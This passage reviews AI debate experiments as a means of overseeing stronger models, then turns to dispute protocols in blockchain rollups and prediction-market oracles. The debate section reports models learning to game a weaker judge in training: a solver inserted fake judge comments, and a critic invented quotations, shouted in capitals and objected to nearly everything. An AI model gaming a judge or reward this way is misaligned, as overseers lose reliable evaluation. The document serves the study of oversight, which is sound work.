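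Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. One critique gave nearly all the benefit.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit for AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after reading the debate.

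| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the first and last changes are statistically significant. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Differences in design may explain part of the contrast. In the proposer-critic format, the critic can agree with a correct solution, whereas here one copy of a strong model always had to make the best case for a falsehood. The judges mostly knew the truth already, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Programs and puzzles also give a judge something to check, which a 100-word argument about aviation policy often does not.

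The most recent debaters in these comparisons are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released stronger models, and results from 2023 show that a null result can soon stop holding for newer models.

### Judges who already hold a view

The founding studies used fictional stories so that judges would begin with no opinion. People usually already have an opinion on real questions, and confirmation bias inclines them to favour whatever supports it.

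Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people, grouped by their prior beliefs, to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Across 448 sessions, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. A consultant who agreed with the judge tended to strengthen the judge's belief whether or not it was true, and judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them.

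Carro and colleagues ran a larger study in which 507 people, split across five conditions, each saw only one debate or consultancy. About half of the participants in each condition started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
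| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise in the first row is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so judges who guessed the second time would have gained almost nine points. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size a final score of 57.6% could still come from guessing. The second row is also compatible with guessing, by the paper's own test. It is more convincing that debate improved human accuracy both here and in the COVID-19 study, while consultancy improved it in neither.

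Panels of human judges did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate.

Discussion among the judges did not help when they were people, and could do harm when they were copies of one AI model. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, a lone dissenter was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one. These results matter for the theory because its use of panels assumes that raters answer independently.

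A judge can also be biased towards the AI itself. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was correct most of the time, but not always. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model's own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Open debate has the same trade-off. A judge who always defers to an adviser that is right 75% of the time scores 75%, so a protocol that encourages doubt improves on this only if it leads judges to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

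In the second study, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the internet, and one group also received research advice from GPT-4. After their research, both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. People could have gotten much of the benefit by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

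### Training debaters against each other

All the experiments so far told already trained models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train models by debate. Training puts much more pressure on the judge, since a model can make millions of attempts to find out what the judge will accept.

Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on the hidden-story task with debaters assigned to sides.

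The most informative training experiment is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. In the one-player version, "Alice" writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether its final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, "Bob" criticises the solution before the judge votes, and his reward is 1 minus Alice's. The same model plays Alice and Bob. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

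When Alice played without Bob, her reward kept rising while her solutions got worse. She had learned to fool the judge, a failure known as *reward hacking*. She inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. When Bob took part, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up.

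Debate's best accuracy was modestly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for one player. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate's stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

In early runs without a word limit, Bob, the second prover, wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, the critic will probably hack the judge by default, and they describe concurrent training runs in which that happened. The wording of Bob's instructions made little difference. One version told him to confirm correct solutions, and he did so at first, but he learned from the reward to object to nearly everything.

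The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and to write his points in capital letters. Letting Alice reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although she also resorted to capitals and accusations.

In a further test, they rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, whatever it was. He learned this slowly, even though the same model readily learned to recognise correct solutions when rewarded directly for doing so. So the critic's main obstacle here was getting the judge to accept the truth, not finding it.

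Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question with fewer resources in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Instead of training models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4-mini write many solutions to each problem and favoured those the judge rated highest. On programming problems, this made the chosen solutions less accurate when the judge worked alone. Adding a critic removed the effect. Also selecting the critic's strongest critiques made no detectable difference, which suggests that a critic that has only been given instructions may be enough.

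In the DeepMind experiment's preliminary runs, by contrast, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and only a critic that trained alongside Alice helped. The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic works until the solver learns to get past it. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions to 28 problems may never reach that point, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledge, but a long training run probably will.

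### What the judges were asked to decide

In the step-checking protocols, the verifier rules only on the one step B disputes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the original proposal was stricter than their experiment in this way. Anthropic (2023) likewise distinguished the original research programme from its own, which centred on two debaters and a question with two possible answers.

| Setting | What the judge reads | What the judge decides |
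|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues | the whole debate, with quotations from the story | which of two answers is right |
| Carro and colleagues | the whole debate | which of two statements is true |
| Elasky and colleagues | the problem, the solution and the arguments | whether the solution is correct |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | the problem, the solution and the critique | whether the final answer is correct |
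| Step-checking protocol with a proof | one step and the entries it depends on | whether that step is correct |

The difference affects how much room there is for persuasion. For a contract of 10,000 clauses, B's whole message in the step-checking protocol is a 14-bit row number, which cannot contain capital letters, invented quotations or an appeal to authority. The word limits in the DeepMind experiment are a rough version of the same restriction, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

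Finding an error can help a critic less in the DeepMind experiment than under the step-checking rules, where A loses as soon as B exposes one false step. In the experiment, a solution with a flawed step can still have the right final answer, so a judge who accepts Bob's point may have to solve the problem again to know who should win. Kenton and colleagues note that this removes some of the theoretical advantage.

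The accuracy figures neither confirm nor refute the theorems, because a judge who has to keep track of a 900-word transcript is doing a different job from a clerk who checks one row. The experiments are better evidence about whether the theorems' conditions hold. They show that a strong critic often finds errors that a weaker judge misses, that some judges then fail to check the critic's claim, and that training can make the critic dishonest.

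These debate experiments provide little evidence about the saving in human work, which is the main point of the theorems. None tests whether the number of human judgements stays constant as the work gets longer. The nearest measurement comes from Michael and colleagues, whose judges saw on average 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) comes closest to implementing a proved protocol with competing provers. Guan and Hou built prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator gives probabilities for the prover's subclaims instead of having to find the false one. They used the same science fiction questions, with GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 in place of the human who checks the last claim.

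Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what the players can learn through training.

Their experiment supports only a narrower conclusion, that rewards copied from a proof do not by themselves produce competent players. Most of the work used a Llama model with one billion parameters, and the largest model had eight billion, far fewer than the models in the other recent experiments. The theorem is about provers that can split a claim sensibly, so provers that can't do this don't test it. The training also departed from the theory by showing the estimator the correct label for each subclaim, whereas the proved protocol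 uses one human judgement at the end of each debate.

There is less evidence about people who judge single steps, and it is older. The physics debates that Barnes and Christiano studied in 2020 narrowed to one small claim, and this led to obfuscated arguments. In the same year, Saunders and colleagues ran experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues have since simulated their own one-prover checks with a language model in the human's place. Answers that survived questioning without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

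A direct test of the step-checking protocol would have to measure how often the opponent names a step that is false, and how often a person then recognises it as false. If both rates were 90%, the protocol would catch 81% of false claims, regardless of the transcript's length. The test would also have to measure how often people uphold a true step that a dishonest opponent has picked because it looks wrong. None of these experiments reports those rates for human judges.

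## Competing provers in systems already in use

Step-checking protocols have run on real computers since 2011, with machine instructions rather than human judgements as the disputed steps. The provers are servers that run a program for a fee, and the verifier is a client whose computer is too slow to run it.

### Several servers and one weak client

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, named this arrangement *refereed delegation of computation*. The client gives the same program to two or more servers and is sure to get the right answer if at least one is honest, without knowing which one.

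If all the servers return the same answer, the client accepts it. If two disagree, the client uses the halving protocol to find the first step where their transcripts differ. Here both servers commit to a transcript, so the client can choose which half to search itself by comparing their states at the midpoint. A program with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. The client then carries out the disputed step and rejects any server that got it wrong.

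The state of a real program may fill gigabytes of memory, so the servers send hashes of it instead. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, describe a hash tree with one branch for every step and one leaf for every block of memory. At the disputed step, a server reveals only the relevant blocks and the hashes that link them to the tree. For a program with *T* steps and memory *S*, the client's work is O(log *S* + log *T*), and each server does about log *S* times the work of running the program alone. Like other methods based on hashes, this one is secure only against cheaters with limited computing power.

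*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) presents Quin, a prototype that applies the search to ordinary Windows programs. Its developers tested it on commercial cloud servers and judged it efficient for both sides. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol that needs only one round and is secure even against servers with unlimited computing power. But that protocol relies on polynomials, so unlike the slower search, it would not work with a lawyer's judgements.

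### Disputes on a blockchain

The largest use of the idea is in cryptocurrency. Every computer that maintains the Ethereum blockchain repeats every computation, which makes computing there expensive. An *optimistic rollup* processes transactions on separate machines and posts only the results to Ethereum. A result stands unless somebody disputes it in time. *Towards a Mechanization of Fraud Proof Games in Lean* (Ceresa and Sánchez) traces these disputes to refereed delegation. In February 2025, the three leading rollups (Arbitrum, Base and Optimism) held more than $30 billion, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025).

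On Arbitrum One, a *proposer* posts a result and a deposit about once an hour. Anyone who disagrees can post a rival result. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step, which Ethereum executes. Arbitrum allows for up to 2⁶⁹ possible points of disagreement, so the two sides first find the disputed block of transactions, then a range of steps within it, and then the single step.

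| Feature of Arbitrum One | Figure |
|---|---|
| Deposit for posting a result | 3,600 ETH |
| Further deposits during a dispute | 555 ETH, then 79 ETH |
| Time allowed for raising a dispute | about 7 days |
| Longest delay if someone disputes at the last moment | 14 days |

*One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) values the main deposit at about $9.8 million and the interest lost by locking it up at $56 an hour. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* describes tests in which the most compute-intensive part of a dispute cost only about $2.50 on a rented server.

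The deposit is large because even a hopeless dispute delays everyone who wants to move money back to Ethereum, by up to a week. In October 2024, Arbitrum One held about $3.4 billion in assets from Ethereum. At 5% a year, a week's delay on that sum costs $3.4 billion × 0.05 ÷ 52, or about $3.27 million, so with a deposit larger than this, an attacker who only wants to cause delay loses more than the delay costs others. Arbitrum set the later deposits so that attackers have to spend about $6.46 for every dollar that defenders spend, even when Ethereum's fees are very high.

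The seven days are there because a rich attacker might pay to keep an opponent's messages off Ethereum. The Ethereum community generally assumes that it would notice such an attack and intervene within a week. The time the computation takes has no bearing on the seven days.

Opening disputes to the public exposed a weakness in the original search. The search compares two particular servers, so *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* points out that it identifies who lied rather than which claim is false. An attacker with a thousand accounts could lose a thousand disputes one after another and keep honest users waiting. Early versions of Arbitrum therefore let only approved parties take part. Its current protocol, BoLD, went live in 2025 and ties each move to a version of the transaction history rather than to the account that made it. If one honest participant goes offline, another can make the next move,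 and all disputes about a result end within the same fixed period.

These systems meet the theorems' conditions unusually well. Everyone has the program, any honest participant can rerun it, and Ethereum gives the same verdict on a step regardless of who asks. Canetti and colleagues cite such uses as evidence that refereed protocols still work when both provers act in their own interest. The money at stake mainly shows that users trust the systems, which is weaker evidence than a long record of disputes that the honest side has won. Arbitrum users also have a separate safeguard, a Security Council of key holders that can override any outcome, as Bankless reported when BoLD launched.

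When the steps are mechanical, a system can use a single prover instead of two opponents. According to Base's specification, a challenger can answer a false result with either a cryptographic proof or a proof signed by secure hardware. A single prover can do this on Base because the program's code is public.

### When nobody cheats

A rollup is safe if one honest party checks every result. But checking costs money, and checkers earn nothing from disputes while all the results are correct. Each checker is therefore tempted to stop and rely on the others, a problem researchers call the *verifier's dilemma*.

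Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, model it as a game between one proposer and one checker. Checking costs *C*. A proposer caught cheating loses a deposit *R* to the checker. If nobody catches the lie, the proposer steals *U* and the checker loses *L*. Each cell gives the checker's payoff first:

| | False result | True result |
|---|---|---|
| Check | *R* − *C*, −*R* | −*C*, 0 |
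| Don't check | −*L*, *U* | 0, 0 |

No cell is stable. If the proposer is always honest, the checker saves *C* by stopping, but a proposer who knows nobody is checking will cheat, and then checking becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize. The proposer cheats with probability *C*/(*R* + *L*), which leaves the checker indifferent between checking and not checking. The checker checks with probability *U*/(*R* + *U*), which leaves the proposer indifferent between cheating and being honest.

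With *C* = $1, *R* = $1 million, *L* = $100,000 and *U* = $1 billion, the checker examines 99.9% of results and the proposer lies about once in 1.1 million results. A lie gets through about once in 1.1 billion results. A bigger deposit makes the checker examine slightly fewer results, because it deters the proposer and leaves fewer lies to catch.

Adding checkers makes things worse. With twelve of them, each examines only 44% of the results, and by the model's formulas about 3.4 lies per billion results get through. (The paper prints a figure a thousand times higher, which is the chance that someone tells a lie and the checkers catch it.)

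These rates are too low for anyone to learn from experience. At one result an hour, one lie in 1.1 million results means one lie every 125 years. A checker who has seen only correct results for a decade cannot tell whether cheating is that rare or has stopped, and users cannot tell whether anyone is still checking. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) applies a stricter standard, under which a system is secure only if honest behaviour is its only stable outcome. By that standard, rollups fail even with one proposer and one checker.

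Real checkers have other reasons to keep checking. Many have their own money on the rollup, and Arbitrum's node software checks results by default without requiring a deposit.

### Paying people to check

Arbitrum pays defenders only 1% of what it confiscates, because a liar could recover a full payout by exposing its own lie from a second account. For one main deposit, 1% is 36 ETH, or about $98,000 at the valuation above. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that running a node costs about $1 an hour, so the bounty would cover about 11 years of checking. If more time than that passes between lies, the bounty alone does not pay for the work.

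*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) examines designs in which only the first successful challenger gets paid. If challengers have to bid for first place and the lying proposer runs the auction, the proposer's allies can outbid everyone because the money goes to their own side. Honest challengers then lose whatever they spent on checking. Sharing the reward among all successful challengers solves this, provided that each share covers the cost of a challenge and the system destroys enough of the proposer's deposit to cause a real loss.

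Kong and colleagues instead pay provers for agreeing, and pay far more for exposing a false agreement. A client hires two provers, Alice and Bob. If their answers and hash trees match, each gets a modest fee. If they differ, the client searches for the false step and pays a large prize to whichever prover was right and nothing to one that was wrong.

Suppose the fee is $10 and the prize is $1,000. Alice and Bob could agree to send the same invented answer and collect $10 each for no work. But either of them could run the program, report the truth and collect $1,000. Neither can trust the other to keep to the plan, so both do the work. When both are honest, the client only has to compare two short messages and never runs the program.

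This deals with laziness and ordinary collusion, because it allows Alice and Bob to talk as much as they like. It fails if they can make a binding agreement to share the prize, or if they are the same person. It also assumes they care more about the payments than about what the client does with the answer.

Mamageishvili and Felten instead propose making checkers post their own results at random times. A checker must do the full computation to find out whether it has to post. If checkers have to post often enough, constant checking becomes a stable strategy. *Looking for Attention* (2025) develops a similar scheme of random attention tests, and Arbitrum has said that future versions of BoLD could include something like it.

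Such schemes reward registered accounts, however, and one operator can register many accounts while running the program once. Let *c* be the hourly cost of running a node and *d* the extra cost of each account. Anchuri and colleagues proved that if the total reward doesn't shrink as accounts join, a stable outcome with one account per operator can include at most

1 + 2*d*/*c*

operators. On Arbitrum One, with *c* = $1.00 and *d* = $0.91, this allows only two. Making each account do a longer proof raises the limit to 29, at the price of a great deal of extra computing. A reward that shrinks when too many accounts register can support 30 operators at the original cost.

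Even where 30 independent operators would be stable, other outcomes may be stable too. If 30 accounts share $90 an hour, an operator with one account earns $1.09 an hour after costs. If 15 operators ran two accounts each, each operator would earn $3.18 an hour, and none would gain by dropping an account. The system would then be paying for 30 checkers but would have only 15 independent ones.

### When the last step is a vote

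Ethereum can execute a machine instruction, but it cannot determine whether a company sold any bitcoin in May. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, needs answers to such questions before it can pay the winners. It gets them from UMA, an *optimistic oracle*. An oracle here is a service that reports facts to blockchain programs.

Somebody proposes an outcome, and if nobody objects in time, it becomes final without a vote. Objecting requires a $750 deposit, according to Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote*. After repeated objections, the holders of UMA's digital token decide the outcome, with each vote weighted by the number of tokens behind it.

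The process so far resembles a rollup's, but the parties never narrow the dispute to one small step, so the voters decide the whole question. Users often start this process. According to Blockport, they disputed the outcomes of over 1,150 markets between January and May 2026, more than in all of 2025.

One of them was about whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's bitcoin-holding company, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6% of the voting power supported "No" in the final review, and many traders were furious. Critics objected to how Polymarket had handled the deadline and to the timing of a clarification. The question sounds purely factual, but settling it required a judgement about how to read the rules, and a narrower question would still have required one.

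The size of the majority is weak evidence that the ruling was right, because UMA's voters are neither equal nor clearly impartial. The Defiant summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, which found that:

- in most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes;
- at least 60% of active voters had links to live Polymarket accounts;
- in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money riding on the outcome.

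The vote therefore lacks the independence that makes a panel of 25 lawyers more reliable than one. Ten wallets that together hold a majority can outvote thousands of small holders, and a voter who has bet on "No" is like a lawyer who owns shares in the supplier. None of this proves that a particular ruling was wrong, or that interested voters changed one.

UMA's token holders vote to settle disputes on Polymarket, so an honest challenger has to predict their vote, which may differ from what happened. On Arbitrum, the honest side can work out Ethereum's verdict in advance by running the program. Yet Arbitrum keeps a council that can overrule this automated verdict, while Polymarket's administrators have little power to reverse a vote.
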